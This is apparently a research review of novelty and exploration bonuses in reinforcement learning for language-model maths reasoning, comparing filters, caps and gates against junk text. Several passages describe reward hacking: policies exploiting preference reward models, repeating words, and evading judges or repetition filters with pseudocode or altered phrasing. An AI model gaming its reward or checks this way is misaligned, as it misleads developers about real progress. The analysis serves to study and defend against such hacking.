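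Writing a program may help because the model has to name each quantity and work through the steps in order. Qwen2.5-Math-7B can also predict very well what a program would print. When asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program and gave the output as 10.816653826391969, which is correct to 14 decimal places. It then gave the exact answer, 3√13.

Some of this accuracy may come from memory. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) concludes that Qwen had memorized MATH-500 problems, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also reports signs of contamination in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Both papers try to explain why the model improves even with spurious rewards, which have little to do with whether an answer is correct. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that such rewards can also help without contamination. The evidence on code is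 mixed. The model stayed accurate when Shao and colleagues changed the numbers in the questions, which memorized answers would not explain. But it stopped using code when they retold the problems with a different story, so the habit seems to depend on familiar wording.

Code also becomes less useful as training proceeds. When Shao and colleagues rewarded correct answers in the usual way, the share of answers with code rose sharply and then declined. By their counts, 47% of answers contained code at step 150. About 74% of those answers were correct, compared with 82% of answers without code. The model may have used code for harder problems, so this comparison isn't a fair test of the two methods. But the model also improved when they rewarded only correct answers without Python, so a developer can discourage code and still train the model successfully.

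This may explain why MERCI scored lower when code could earn the bonus, even though code is useful. The bonus might have kept the model writing code after its ordinary reasoning had become more reliable. Neither paper tested this.

If 65% of the original model's answers contain code, then code is not rare, and the coin flipping network may have scored it highly for some other reason. For example, each program may look new because its variables and numbers differ. It is also possible that MERCI's training problems prompt less code than MATH-500 does. If they prompt as much, the content filter affects most responses at the start of training, not just a few odd ones.

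Code can also become more common in a model's answers even when the reward doesn't favor it. When Shao and colleagues rewarded answers at random, the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers containing code eventually reached 95.6%, and accuracy rose by 21.4 points. In the revised version of their paper, they attribute this to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits the size of each update, and show that it can reinforce habits the model already has even when the rewards carry no information. More code during training would therefore point to an exploration bonus as the cause only if the increase were larger than with a random bonus.

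### Useful text that resembles junk

A filter's mistakes depend on the model as well as the task. Starting answers with Python lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 19.4 points, so a rule against code would remove something harmful from its answers, but the same rule would remove something useful from the answers of the math version of the model.

A filter for rare characters could withhold the bonus from the solutions that exploration is meant to find, because new methods often bring new notation. For example, a model that normally solves geometry problems with coordinates might try complex numbers or vectors, which use symbols that are unfamiliar in its solutions. Qwen models can also reason in Chinese, and a filter that counts Chinese characters as rare in a mostly English dataset would deny the bonus to a sound Chinese argument. If developers reused the filter on prompts in many languages,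 it would do the most harm in the languages with the least training data.

Repetition can be useful too. In the logarithm problem, the model trained without MERCI finds *x* and then works out *y* by the same steps, which makes much of the text nearly identical. A model that checks an answer by substituting it into the original equations has to write those equations again.

Such mistakes are a reason to withhold the bonus rather than impose a penalty. If MERCI's filter wrongly flags a correct solution in Chinese, the solution loses its bonus but training still reinforces it, whereas a large enough penalty would make training discourage it.

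### Counting repeated phrases

Repetition is the easiest kind of junk to measure. A program can split a response into n-grams, which are overlapping runs of n tokens, and count how many repeat an earlier one. For example, ten copies of a 20-token sentence that has no internal repetition contain 197 four-token runs, but only 20 different ones, so 90% are repeats. In a varied 200-token solution that restates one 20-token equation, only 17 of the 197 runs, or 9%, are repeats.

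A developer could withhold the bonus when the share exceeds a threshold between these two, or subtract a penalty that grows with the share. A penalty for repeated phrases improved results in the earlier experiment where a Llama model learned to lengthen its answers by repeating itself. But exact matching is easy to evade. If the model changes every fourth token each time it repeats the sentence, no four-token run occurs twice. The model could also repeat the same idea in different words.

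### Keeping novel text readable

Gibberish was already a concern in an earlier use of novelty rewards. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, trained one language model to find prompts that make another produce toxic text. Developers use this kind of testing, called red-teaming, to find a model's weaknesses before release. The first model's objective had four parts:

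R(y) − β D(π ‖ π_ref) − λ log π(x) + (the sum of λᵢBᵢ(x) over the novelty rewards)

R(y) is the toxicity score of the response y to the prompt x. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy π has moved from a reference model π_ref, here the model before training. The third part is an entropy bonus for unlikely prompts. The novelty rewards Bᵢ are higher for prompts that share few n-grams with earlier prompts or differ from them in meaning.

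The KL penalty is meant to keep the prompts close to natural language rather than gibberish. Hong and colleagues say that too strong a penalty makes the prompts less effective, because it holds the policy close to a reference model that may be poor at red-teaming. They also warn that developers must tune the weights of the novelty rewards to keep novelty from dominating, and that the right weights may depend on the model or task.

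This objective can miss some junk text. The n-gram reward compares a prompt only with earlier prompts, so ten copies of a new sentence can count as novel. The KL penalty measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, not whether the text is nonsense. If the reference model gives a strange character a probability of one in a million and the policy raises it to one half, the log-ratio in the penalty is log(500,000), or about 13. If the policy leaves the probability at one in a million, the log-ratio is zero even when the character appears. The penalty can therefore keep strange characters from becoming common, but it doesn't identify the first ones. GRPO's original objective also includes a KL penalty, while DAPO drops it.

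A gibberish classifier, trained on examples of ordinary and nonsensical text, uses the text itself to estimate the probability that a passage makes sense. Developers can add this estimate to the reward or withhold the bonus from any passage that scores below a cutoff. However, a classifier trained on everyday prose might label dense algebra as gibberish, and it would probably accept a fluent paragraph that does nothing to solve the problem.

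### Adding penalties during training

A fixed list covers only the junk that developers have thought of. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) describe Dynalize, a method that extends the list during training, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They designed it for preference reward models, which learn from human comparisons to predict which responses people would prefer. These models are useful for tasks without checkable answers, but a policy can learn to exploit their mistakes.

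Every five training steps, a large language model called the proposer reads 32 recent responses, two from each of 16 groups. It is also given their scores and whether each scored above or below its group's average. It looks for flaws in the better-scoring responses, because training already discourages the others. If it finds the same flaw in at least two groups, it writes a short description that a judge can check against a single response. A second pass discards the description if an existing penalty covers the flaw. Each round adds at most one penalty and drops any that no sampled response triggers.

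A smaller model then judges every training response against the whole list, and the reward becomes

preference score − 0.5 × (the number of penalties that apply)

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps to write replies in counselling conversations, and trained another to write short stories. They compared each run with one that used the preference score alone, and tested the results on separate benchmarks:

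| Task and benchmark scale | Training | Best score | Score at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, 1 to 6 | Preference score alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| | With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing, 0 to 100 | Preference score alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| | With evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

When training used only the preference score, the score kept rising while the benchmark results fell. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The penalties prevented most of the decline.

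At step 15 of the creative-writing run, the proposer added a penalty for garbled text, defined as random non-English characters, malformed words or broken phrases mid-sentence. One example was a pair of Chinese characters in an English phrase. The reward had no novelty term, so rare characters again appeared without an exploration bonus. Baldo and colleagues didn't test this penalty separately from the other 14 in that run, so its share of the improvement is unknown.

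The comparisons use one run of each kind. The language model GLM 5.2 was both the proposer and the benchmark judge, which could have favoured the method. Two other judges gave similar results for counselling, but Baldo and colleagues report no such check for creative writing.

The method can react only to flaws that have already appeared. In the counselling run without penalties, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With the evolving penalties, the share grew in the same way until the proposer added a penalty that covered this opening.

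Some of the penalties would also be wrong for other tasks, or even for other stories. One penalizes repeating a line from the prompt as a refrain, and another penalizes including system logs or official documents, but good stories can do either. Mathematical solutions often need to repeat a line from the problem.

Nobody seems to have tried evolving rules on an exploration bonus. A developer could show the proposer the responses with the largest bonuses, then use its descriptions to decide which responses should get no bonus, instead of subtracting a penalty. This would take considerable compute, since a judge would have to read all of the roughly 490,000 responses in a run the size of MERCI's.

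The policy could also learn to get around the judge. Baldo and colleagues saw something similar when they retrained their counselling reward model with about 15,000 extra comparisons that marked down the known flaws. The policy exploited the new reward model too, mostly in different ways. Any junk that the judge misses still earns the exploration bonus. Suppose the judge catches 95% of Python blocks but only 20% of programs written in informal pseudocode. Pseudocode then keeps its bonus 16 times as often as Python does, so training reinforces it more. The proposer can write a rule against pseudocode, but only once enough of it has appeared in the responses it samples.

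## Can a token's probability separate useful rarity from noise?

A judge model has to read every response, but the training software already has the probability the model gave each token as it wrote. Several research groups have used this number to decide which rare tokens should influence training. But useful tokens can be rare too. In the middle of a calculation, an unexpected "wait" may start a better line of reasoning, while an unexpected "cost" is probably a mistake.

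### Why rare tokens cause large updates

Before each token, a language model gives every entry in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose the software draws a token with probability p in a response with advantage A. The update then pushes the logits in proportion to

A × (1 − p) for the token drawn, and −A × pⱼ for every other token j

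Ignoring signs, these add up to 2A(1 − p). Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026), of Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, derive this result in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*. It means that the rarer a token was, the larger the update. For example, suppose there are only two possible tokens, the advantage is 1 and the software changes each logit by a tenth of the amount in the formula:

| Probability of the token drawn | Total push on the logits | Probability after the update | Relative change |
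|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.0122 | +22% |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.9018 | +0.2% |

The rare token is reinforced about ten times as strongly. This is useful if the token was part of a good idea, but not if it was a stray character in a solution that happened to be correct.

The Qwen Pilot Team found that rare tokens accounted for most of the total gradient in a training step, even though the model seldom writes them. In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that these large updates hinder learning from likely tokens.

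### Protecting some rare tokens

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, argue that ordinary training penalizes some rare tokens too much. They use the term "reasoning sparks" for words that can open a new line of reasoning, such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps". Such words are more common in wrong answers, so GRPO keeps lowering their probability. An entropy bonus did not solve this, and it made the model write more irrelevant tokens, such as "cost" and "fine".

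Their method, Low-probability Regularization (Lp-Reg), treats a token as noise if its probability is at most 2% of the most likely token's. If the most likely token has a probability of 90%, the threshold is 1.8%, so a token with a probability of 1% counts as noise. If the most likely token has a probability of 20%, the threshold drops to 0.4%, and a 1% token no longer counts as noise.

The software then copies the probabilities, sets the presumed noise to zero, and scales up the rest so they sum to 1. It penalizes the policy for differing from this copy, but only at tokens that are in the least probable 1% or 0.5% of the batch (depending on the model), are above the noise threshold, and belong to a response with a negative advantage. This penalty doesn't protect presumed noise, but the model can still write it and GRPO still trains on it.

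Huang and colleagues describe the penalty as a shield for the rare tokens that pass the threshold. The formula suggests something different for their best runs, which used each batch of responses for only one update. In those runs, the cleaned-up copy comes from the same policy that the update is changing. If the tokens above the threshold have a total probability of S, the copy gives each one π/S, and the penalty is

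(the sum of (π/S) × log((π/S)/π) over those tokens) = −log S

The penalty depends only on how much probability the model gives to presumed noise. If that share is 2%, the penalty is 0.02 whether "wait" has a probability of 2.5% or 5%. The penalty therefore discourages noise but does not directly support "wait". Words like "wait" still stayed more common than under GRPO, so the penalty may support them indirectly.

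Huang and colleagues trained two models and report the best average accuracy that each method reached on five mathematics benchmarks. These are the runs with one update per batch:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.6 | 57.4 |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 23.3 | 50.4 |
| Lp-Reg | 52.5 | 60.2 |

The larger model also trained stably with Lp-Reg for 3,000 steps. But when the software reused each batch for eight updates, Lp-Reg scored 50.6 and 57.1 on the two models, and at least one competing method did slightly better on each.

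The results show that selective protection can work much better than encouraging randomness everywhere. They are weaker evidence that the threshold recognizes noise. Words like "wait" had a higher average probability than words like "cost" throughout training, but Huang and colleagues chose the example words themselves and give no error rate for the filter. In one response they print, the filter kept "Then" and "Wait" but rejected "We", "also" and "that", which are not junk.

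### Training only at uncertain positions

MERCI's percentile filter limits which tokens earn a bonus. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* applied a similar limit to training itself, using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch to update the model. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was at least as good as with all tokens:

| Model | All tokens | Highest-entropy 20% |
|---|---|---|
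| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 |

Training on only the other 80% worked much worse, so most of the learning seems to happen at uncertain positions. The benefit may depend on model size. Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried the same rule on smaller Qwen2.5 models in *Which Tokens Matter?*. Average accuracy fell from 12.2% to 11.6% at 1.5 billion parameters and from 18.5% to 17.9% at three billion, but rose from 29.1% to 29.9% at seven billion.

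The rule cannot separate useful rare tokens from noise, because entropy measures how uncertain the model is at a position, whichever token is drawn there. The model trains on both "wait" and "cost" at an uncertain position and on neither at a confident one. In a sample of Qwen3-8B's responses, the top 20% of positions had an entropy of at least 0.672. The earlier example with probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% has an entropy of 0.39, so a 5% token there would have no effect on training even if it turned a wrong solution into a correct one.

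### What happens without rare tokens

The Qwen Pilot Team tested whether a model can learn without rare tokens. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, using 512 problems per step and 16 responses to each, and generated the responses with top-p sampling. This method keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total and excludes the rest. Even with a total of 95%, accuracy was substantially lower than with no restriction, and it fell sharply as the total decreased. The paper plots these results but gives no exact scores.

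In another experiment, the team kept all tokens but gave rare ones more weight, multiplying each token's advantage by 1 + 0.2(1 − p). A token with a probability of 1% gets a weight of 1.198, and one with 90% gets 1.02. They compared this with Yang, Luo and colleagues' rule, which does the opposite. It multiplies the advantage by 0.9 + 0.1p, for weights of 0.901 and 0.99. The scores are averages over three mathematics benchmarks:

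| Weight of rare tokens | Average accuracy | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as other tokens | 42.1 | 57.9 |
| Lower | 43.1 | 53.6 |
| Higher | 43.8 | 62.3 |

Both changes raised average accuracy, so that measure doesn't settle whether rare tokens should get more weight or less. Pass@16 was clearly better when they got more. However, the run that gave them less weight also had a tighter cap on how much an update could raise a token's probability, because training was unstable with the usual cap. The tighter cap may have reduced exploration by itself.

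Top-p sampling and Lp-Reg's noise threshold exclude different tokens. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 96%, "wait" has 3%, and all the others share the last 1%. Top-p sampling at 95% keeps only the first token, but Lp-Reg's threshold is 1.92%, so "wait" passes. Top-p sampling also prevents the model from writing the tokens it excludes, while Lp-Reg does not. The top-p experiment shows that removing the last 5% of probability is harmful, but not whether the tokens below Lp-Reg's threshold are worth keeping.

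In one of Huang and colleagues' experiments, tokens below the noise threshold seem to have had no influence on the update, though the description is hard to follow. Entropy rose sharply and training collapsed. If this reading is right, even presumed noise has to stay in the training data so that the model can learn not to write it.

### Rare tokens in right and wrong answers

*A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a similar collapse after restricting updates from rare tokens with negative advantages. A formula from Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entropy*, helps to explain why. If an update raises one token's logit by a small amount Δ, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are changes by about

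−2Δp × (p/β − 1)

Here β is the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. With probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%, β is 0.815. A 5% token is well below that, so raising its logit spreads the probabilities out, and lowering it concentrates them. Ordinary training raises the logits of rare tokens in correct answers and lowers those of rare tokens in wrong answers, so the two effects counteract each other. If the software ignores only the rare tokens in wrong answers, nothing offsets the spreading.

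One reason to discount rare tokens only in correct answers is that they can be rewarded there without helping to produce the answer. *STAPO* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes unstable training to about 0.01% of tokens, which are rare and contribute little to a correct answer but receive its full reward. Its method removes these tokens from the update.

*Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a correct solution to a geometry problem that began with a pointless table, some Korean text and the word "Daisy". This junk received the same advantage as the reasoning, 2.65. The researchers also had the language model Claude Opus 5.5 mark local errors in responses with positive advantages during the first 50 updates of a GRPO run without an exploration bonus. The marked passages contained between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens at the checkpoints they examined, so errors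 persisted through this period.

Their method, TACO, flags a token if

p < 0.01 × e^(−H)

where H is the entropy at that position. With an entropy of 0.39, the cutoff is about 0.7%, and with an entropy of 2 it is about 0.14%. The method is thus more tolerant of rare tokens where the model is unsure. A flagged token in a correct response keeps between 10% and 100% of its advantage, with the rarest tokens keeping the least. Negative advantages don't change.

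Lou and colleagues trained each model three times with each method and averaged the scores over eight mathematics and science benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO | STAPO | TACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6 | 29.3 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.6 | 41.6 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.1 | 44.9 | 46.3 |

They then tested variants of TACO on the smallest model. The full method scored 31.7, compared with 29.8 when it judged tokens by probability without considering entropy, and 29.1 when flagged tokens lost all their credit. These drops are several times larger than the variation between repeated runs of the full method, which was about 0.5 points. It therefore seems to help to consider context when judging a rare token, and to leave flagged tokens some credit in case the judgement is wrong.

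Lv and colleagues also adjust for entropy, but they exclude rare tokens from both right and wrong answers. Their method drops any token with a probability below e^(−7H), where H is the entropy, along with the most predictable tokens. It raised the three-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 18.5% to 21.8%, but without the cutoff for rare tokens, accuracy was only 18.4%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model also lost its whole gain without the cutoff. These results come from single runs, but they show that excluding rare tokens from wrong answers doesn't always make training collapse. Dropping the most predictable tokens as well may have helped to keep the probabilities from spreading out or narrowing too far.

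### Junk that becomes probable

Huang, Lou, Lv and their colleagues tested their methods on models rewarded for correct answers but not for novelty. The junk in those runs was mostly accidental. An exploration bonus could repeatedly reward the same kind of junk, making it more probable each time.

Suppose a stray character starts with a probability of 0.05% at a position where the entropy is 0.39 and the most likely token has a probability of 90%. If each rewarded appearance raises the character's odds by 20% with full credit, it would rise above TACO's cutoff after about 14 appearances. TACO's reduced credit would delay this to about 45 appearances but not prevent it. Without TACO, the character would rise above Lp-Reg's noise threshold after about 20 appearances, and Lp-Reg would then treat it like a rare "wait".

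TACO would do nothing about a wrong answer's bonus if the answer's advantage stayed negative. In the earlier group of eight, the advantage does stay negative under MERCI's cap.

Other kinds of junk are not rare even at the start. Repeated phrases soon become predictable. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote code before reinforcement learning, so a block of Python would contain few tokens improbable enough to flag. Of the three kinds of junk that Zhang and colleagues name, only rare characters are suited to a probability threshold.

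Developers could instead calculate the threshold with a frozen copy of the original model. Stray characters would then stay below it however often the policy wrote them. But the filter would also keep flagging useful tokens that the policy had learned to write during training. The Qwen Pilot Team found that the tokens whose probability rose most during successful training tended to have low probability under the original model.

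## Can the bonus be paid in a way that makes junk unprofitable?

The filters described so far have to recognize junk before they can withhold its bonus. A developer can also restrict the bonus without identifying junk, for example by limiting the bonus's size or giving it only to correct answers.

Junk is profitable if adding it to a response raises the response's expected advantage. It earns extra bonus but may spoil an answer that would otherwise have been correct.

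### Capping the advantage

Zhang and colleagues limit the bonus in proportion to the advantage a response already has. Let A be that advantage, z the standardized bonus with negative values set to zero, and γ the weight of the bonus. MERCI's new advantage is the smaller of

A + γz and A + 0.5|A|

An advantage of 1 can therefore rise to at most 1.5, and an advantage of −1 to at most −0.5. The update still discourages a wrong answer full of junk, but only half as strongly as it would without the bonus.

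In the mathematics runs with GRPO, γ peaks at 0.4. In a group of eight, z cannot exceed √7, or about 2.65, so the bonus can add at most 1.06 even before the cap:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Highest with bonus | Advantage if wrong | Highest with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | 3.70 | −0.38 | −0.19 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 2.60 | −0.58 | −0.29 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.50 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
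| 7 | 0.38 | 0.57 | −2.65 | −1.59 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | | |

The cap restrains wrong answers most on hard problems. With two correct answers out of eight, a wrong answer reaches its cap once its novelty is 0.72 standard deviations above the group's average, and adding more junk then earns no extra bonus. A correct answer in the same group reaches its cap only at 2.17 standard deviations.

When all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero, and so is the cap on MERCI's bonus. Junk earns no bonus in such a group, but neither does a promising new idea. The bonus adds no signal where the outcome reward gives none, so it can only change how much the model learns from groups that contain both correct and wrong answers.

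### Capping the reward

Dai and colleagues cap CDE's surprisal bonus against the reward instead:

new reward = r + ω × min(|r|/3, average surprisal)

Here r is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and ω is a weight that changes during training. When ω is 1, the bonus can't exceed a third, so a wrong answer's reward stays at or below −0.67.

However, the bonus is added before GRPO standardizes the rewards, so a wrong answer can get a positive advantage even though the cap keeps its reward negative. Suppose all eight answers are wrong. Seven each have an average surprisal of 0.2, and the eighth, which contains some junk, has 0.3. The rewards are −0.8 seven times and −0.7 once. After standardizing, the answer with junk has an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would get, and the others have −0.38.

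The cap helps in such a group only when all eight responses have an average surprisal above 0.33. Their rewards are then equal, and the model learns nothing from them. Wrong answers can also become more likely in Dai and colleagues' theoretical analysis. In their idealized training step, the probability of a response rises whenever its reward exceeds a kind of average over all responses, even if the reward and the average are both negative.

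The PPO version avoids this problem by adding the bonus to each token's advantage and capping it at a third of the advantage's size. An advantage of −1 can therefore rise only to −0.67, and an advantage of zero stays at zero.

Dai and colleagues tested CDE by training Qwen3-4B-Base for 300 steps and averaging its accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks. Under GRPO, the surprisal bonus raised the average from 48.2% to 50.6%, and pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 41.9% to 48.5%. Under PPO, the bonus for disagreement among value estimators raised the average from 46.5% to 48.6% with sixteen estimators, but only to 46.6% with two.

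Dai and colleagues also tracked perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns text a lower probability. Early in ordinary GRPO training, wrong answers had higher perplexity than correct ones, but this difference later disappeared. With the bonus, it lasted throughout training. They interpret this as better calibration, meaning that the model's confidence continued to reflect whether it was right. Improbable junk in wrong answers would produce the same pattern, and they report no check of the text that could distinguish between the two explanations.

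### Reducing the bonus over time

A developer can also withdraw the bonus as training proceeds, so that junk has less time to spread. Dai and colleagues compared four schedules for the surprisal bonus:

| Schedule | Average accuracy | Pass@16, AMC23 | Pass@16, AIME 2024 | Pass@16, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2 | 91.1 | 41.9 | 39.2 |
| Constant | 48.2 | 84.6 | 39.0 | 36.2 |
| Linear decrease | 48.7 | 91.9 | 40.4 | 40.4 |
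| Cosine decrease | 49.7 | 90.0 | 44.9 | 40.7 |
| Large at first, then removed in steps | 50.6 | 89.2 | 48.5 | 40.3 |

(The paper prints slightly different pass@16 figures for some of these runs in its main results.)

The constant bonus left average accuracy unchanged and lowered pass@16 on all three benchmarks, although it was meant to help the model find more solutions. The entropy of the model's output also kept fluctuating. Dai and colleagues conclude that the bonus should be strong early and then disappear. The runs measured accuracy but not junk, so the results fit two explanations equally well. The lasting bonus may have given junk time to spread, or it may simply have drawn training away from correct answers.

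The best schedule for the bonus's weight may depend on the estimator. Dai and colleagues kept the weight constant for the bonus based on disagreement, which shrinks on its own during training, and that bonus still improved accuracy.

MERCI raises the bonus weight for ten steps, then lowers it along a cosine curve until step 200, where it reaches a tenth of its peak. The main GRPO runs ended at step 120, when the weight was still 0.18, or 44% of the peak. The weight averaged about 77% of its peak over the whole run, so the schedule removed less than a quarter of the bonus.

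Removing the bonus also doesn't undo what the model has learned. Once the bonus is gone, wrong answers with junk get their full penalty again. But a correct answer with a needless block of code still has the same positive advantage as one without it, so training doesn't discourage the code unless it causes mistakes.

### Paying only for correct answers

A correctness gate gives the bonus only to responses with a correct final answer. In *ExTra*, Hu and colleagues compute a sentence embedding for each response, which is a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning. The bonus for a correct response with embedding e is

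1 − (the highest cosine similarity between e and any e′ in memory)

The memory holds up to six recent correct responses to the same problem, along with the other correct responses in the current group. A response that closely matches any of them earns almost no bonus. Hu and colleagues add the bonus, with a weight of 1, to the standardized advantage.

The gate guarantees that novelty never lifts a wrong answer above a correct one, but a group without a correct answer earns no bonus. For those problems, ExTra selects the partial solution with the lowest average entropy from the failed attempts and has the model continue from there in a later batch. In a test on 600 partial solutions, low entropy weakly predicted that the model could finish correctly, with a correlation of −0.23 within each problem. Repetitive text also has low entropy, so ExTra might select a looping attempt. The damage should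 be limited because the model trains only on the text it adds.

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and averaged the results over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Single answers | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1 | 66.4 |
| With restarts from partial solutions | 48.0 | 65.2 |
| With the gated bonus | 51.1 | 70.6 |
| With both | 52.0 | 73.2 |

The gated bonus accounts for most of the improvement in single-answer accuracy. On a second model, Nemotron-1.5B, the full method raised single-answer accuracy from 57.9% to 58.9% and pass@16 from 77.2% to 79.8%. Hu and colleagues didn't test the bonus without the gate, so the results don't show how much the gate contributed.

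Too large a bonus can do harm even with a gate. With restarts in every run, increasing the bonus's weight from 1 to 5 reduced single-answer accuracy from 52.0% to 41.6% and pass@16 from 73.2% to 60.9%. At weight 5, both scores were well below those of plain GRPO. Wrong answers couldn't earn the bonus, so the harm must have come from the way it reinforced correct ones. It may have favoured correct answers with odd text in them or made the updates too large.

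Hu and colleagues also report that the trained model's responses were more diverse, with fewer shared phrases and larger differences in meaning. The measure of meaning relies on the same kind of embedding as the bonus, so the model had been trained to do well on it. Neither measure distinguishes a new method from new junk.

### A gated bonus trained on puzzles

In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil and colleagues also use a gate. Their top-100 surprisal bonus compares only the correct responses to the same problem, so a correct response that is less surprising than the others loses some of its reward. If only one response is correct, it gets no bonus because there is nothing to compare it with.

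They first fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model on worked solutions to logic puzzles. They then trained it on four kinds of puzzle with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that limits update size per response instead of per token. Neither stage included mathematics problems. They tested each version on OlymMATH-Hard, which has 100 difficult mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. Pass@32 was 16.0% for the original model, 23.0% after fine-tuning, 29.0% after GSPO and 36.0% after GSPO with the bonus.

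The last improvement is less certain than it looks. The model trained with the bonus solved 16 problems that the other did not, but failed on nine that the other solved. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 23% of the time. Maniparambil and colleagues also chose the bonus model's checkpoint at the point where its mathematics score peaked. The results elsewhere were mixed:

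| Test | GSPO | GSPO with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, pass@32 | 75.4 | 76.7 |
| OlymMATH-Easy, pass@32 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
| Bridges puzzles, single answers | 79.5 | 46.0 |
| Pattern puzzles, single answers | 53.5 | 66.7 |
| Undead puzzles, single answers | 57.0 | 47.0 |
| Galaxies puzzles, single answers | 65.0 | 67.5 |

The model with the bonus averaged 56.8% on its training puzzles, compared with 63.8% without it. Its puzzle scores peaked at an earlier checkpoint, but even there it did worse on Bridges and Undead.

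The paper contains some of the best evidence that a novelty bonus can change reasoning and not just wording. A small classifier labelled passages of each response by their purpose. On OlymMATH-Hard, ordinary GSPO reduced the average number of passages per response that proposed a tentative idea from 2.02 to 0.59, and the number that abandoned an approach from 0.41 to 0.08. With the bonus, the averages were 1.20 and 0.41. A repetition filter might have flagged one successful response to a geometry problem, which recalculated the same angle in several coordinate systems before recognizing that the angle between two lines should be acute.

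These habits explain only part of the improvement, though. The model with the bonus produced 24 correct responses to the 16 problems that only it solved. Only three of those responses combined a tentative idea with a change of course in the way the researchers were looking for. The classifier also has a category for filler and formatting, but the paper reports its share only for text written before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether the bonus increased filler.

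Maniparambil and colleagues tried other ways to encourage variety in smaller pilot runs, which used two kinds of puzzle and shorter responses:

| Pilot | Pass@32 on OlymMATH-Hard |
|---|---|
| Novelty bonus | 28.0 |
| Entropy bonus in the training objective | 28.0 |
| Entropy term in the advantage | 17.0 |
| Entropy term in the advantage, with a KL penalty | 14.0 |

The runs with the entropy bonus and the novelty bonus tied at their best checkpoints, but the entropy run peaked at step 5 and then got worse, while the novelty run stayed stable through step 20. The two versions with an entropy term in the advantage, which adapt Cheng and colleagues' method, scored far lower. The paper's only result for GSPO alone is 29.0% from the full-scale run, so the pilots don't show that either bonus was better than none.

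### Paying only for wrong answers

Gao and colleagues, who developed IMAGINE, do the reverse and give the bonus only to incorrect responses. They argue that exploration is most useful on hard problems, where nearly all answers are wrong and the outcome reward offers little guidance. They also warn that a bonus on correct answers can disrupt solutions that already work. The total bonus shrinks automatically as the model improves, because fewer of its answers are wrong.

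If e is the prediction error for a response, the bonus is

0.5 × (e − the lowest error in the batch) / (the highest − the lowest) × 40/(40 + n)

where n grows during training and appears to count steps. On that reading, the bonus halves by step 40 and falls to 14% of its initial size by step 250. IMAGINE adds it after calculating the advantages, because standardizing a combined reward could turn a correct answer's positive advantage negative.

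Gao and colleagues used groups of five. If one answer is correct, each wrong one has an advantage of −0.5, and the full bonus raises this to zero. If all five are wrong, their advantages start at zero, and the full bonus raises a response to +0.5. The bonus can't lift a wrong answer above a correct one in the same group, because standardizing rewards of 0 and 1 separates them by at least 2. But on a problem that the model never solves, training reinforces whatever wrong answer looks newest.

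Scaling by the highest and lowest errors also lets one strange response take most of the bonus. If a string of gibberish has an error of 100 and every other response in the batch has an error between 0 and 10, the gibberish gets the full bonus of 0.5 and no other response gets more than 0.05.

Despite this, IMAGINE improved accuracy on every task in the main experiments with Qwen2.5-3B:

| Task | PPO | With IMAGINE | GRPO | With IMAGINE |
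|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.5 | 81.7 | 80.8 | 82.5 |
| Countdown, 3 or 4 numbers | 55.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 71.3 |
| Countdown, 4 numbers | 33.1 | 38.1 | 38.7 | 47.4 |

Each figure is an average over five runs. The spread was large on the hardest task, at about 5 points for GRPO alone and 6 with IMAGINE. Gao and colleagues also report a 22% improvement on AIME 2024, or 11 problems solved instead of 9.

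Countdown may suit this kind of bonus unusually well. A player who has failed with addition and subtraction should try other operations, so a novel wrong answer is often progress. In one example, the model trained with GRPO kept repeating similar attempts without multiplication, while the model trained with IMAGINE found the answer. In a long proof, many more of the possible novel attempts are useless.

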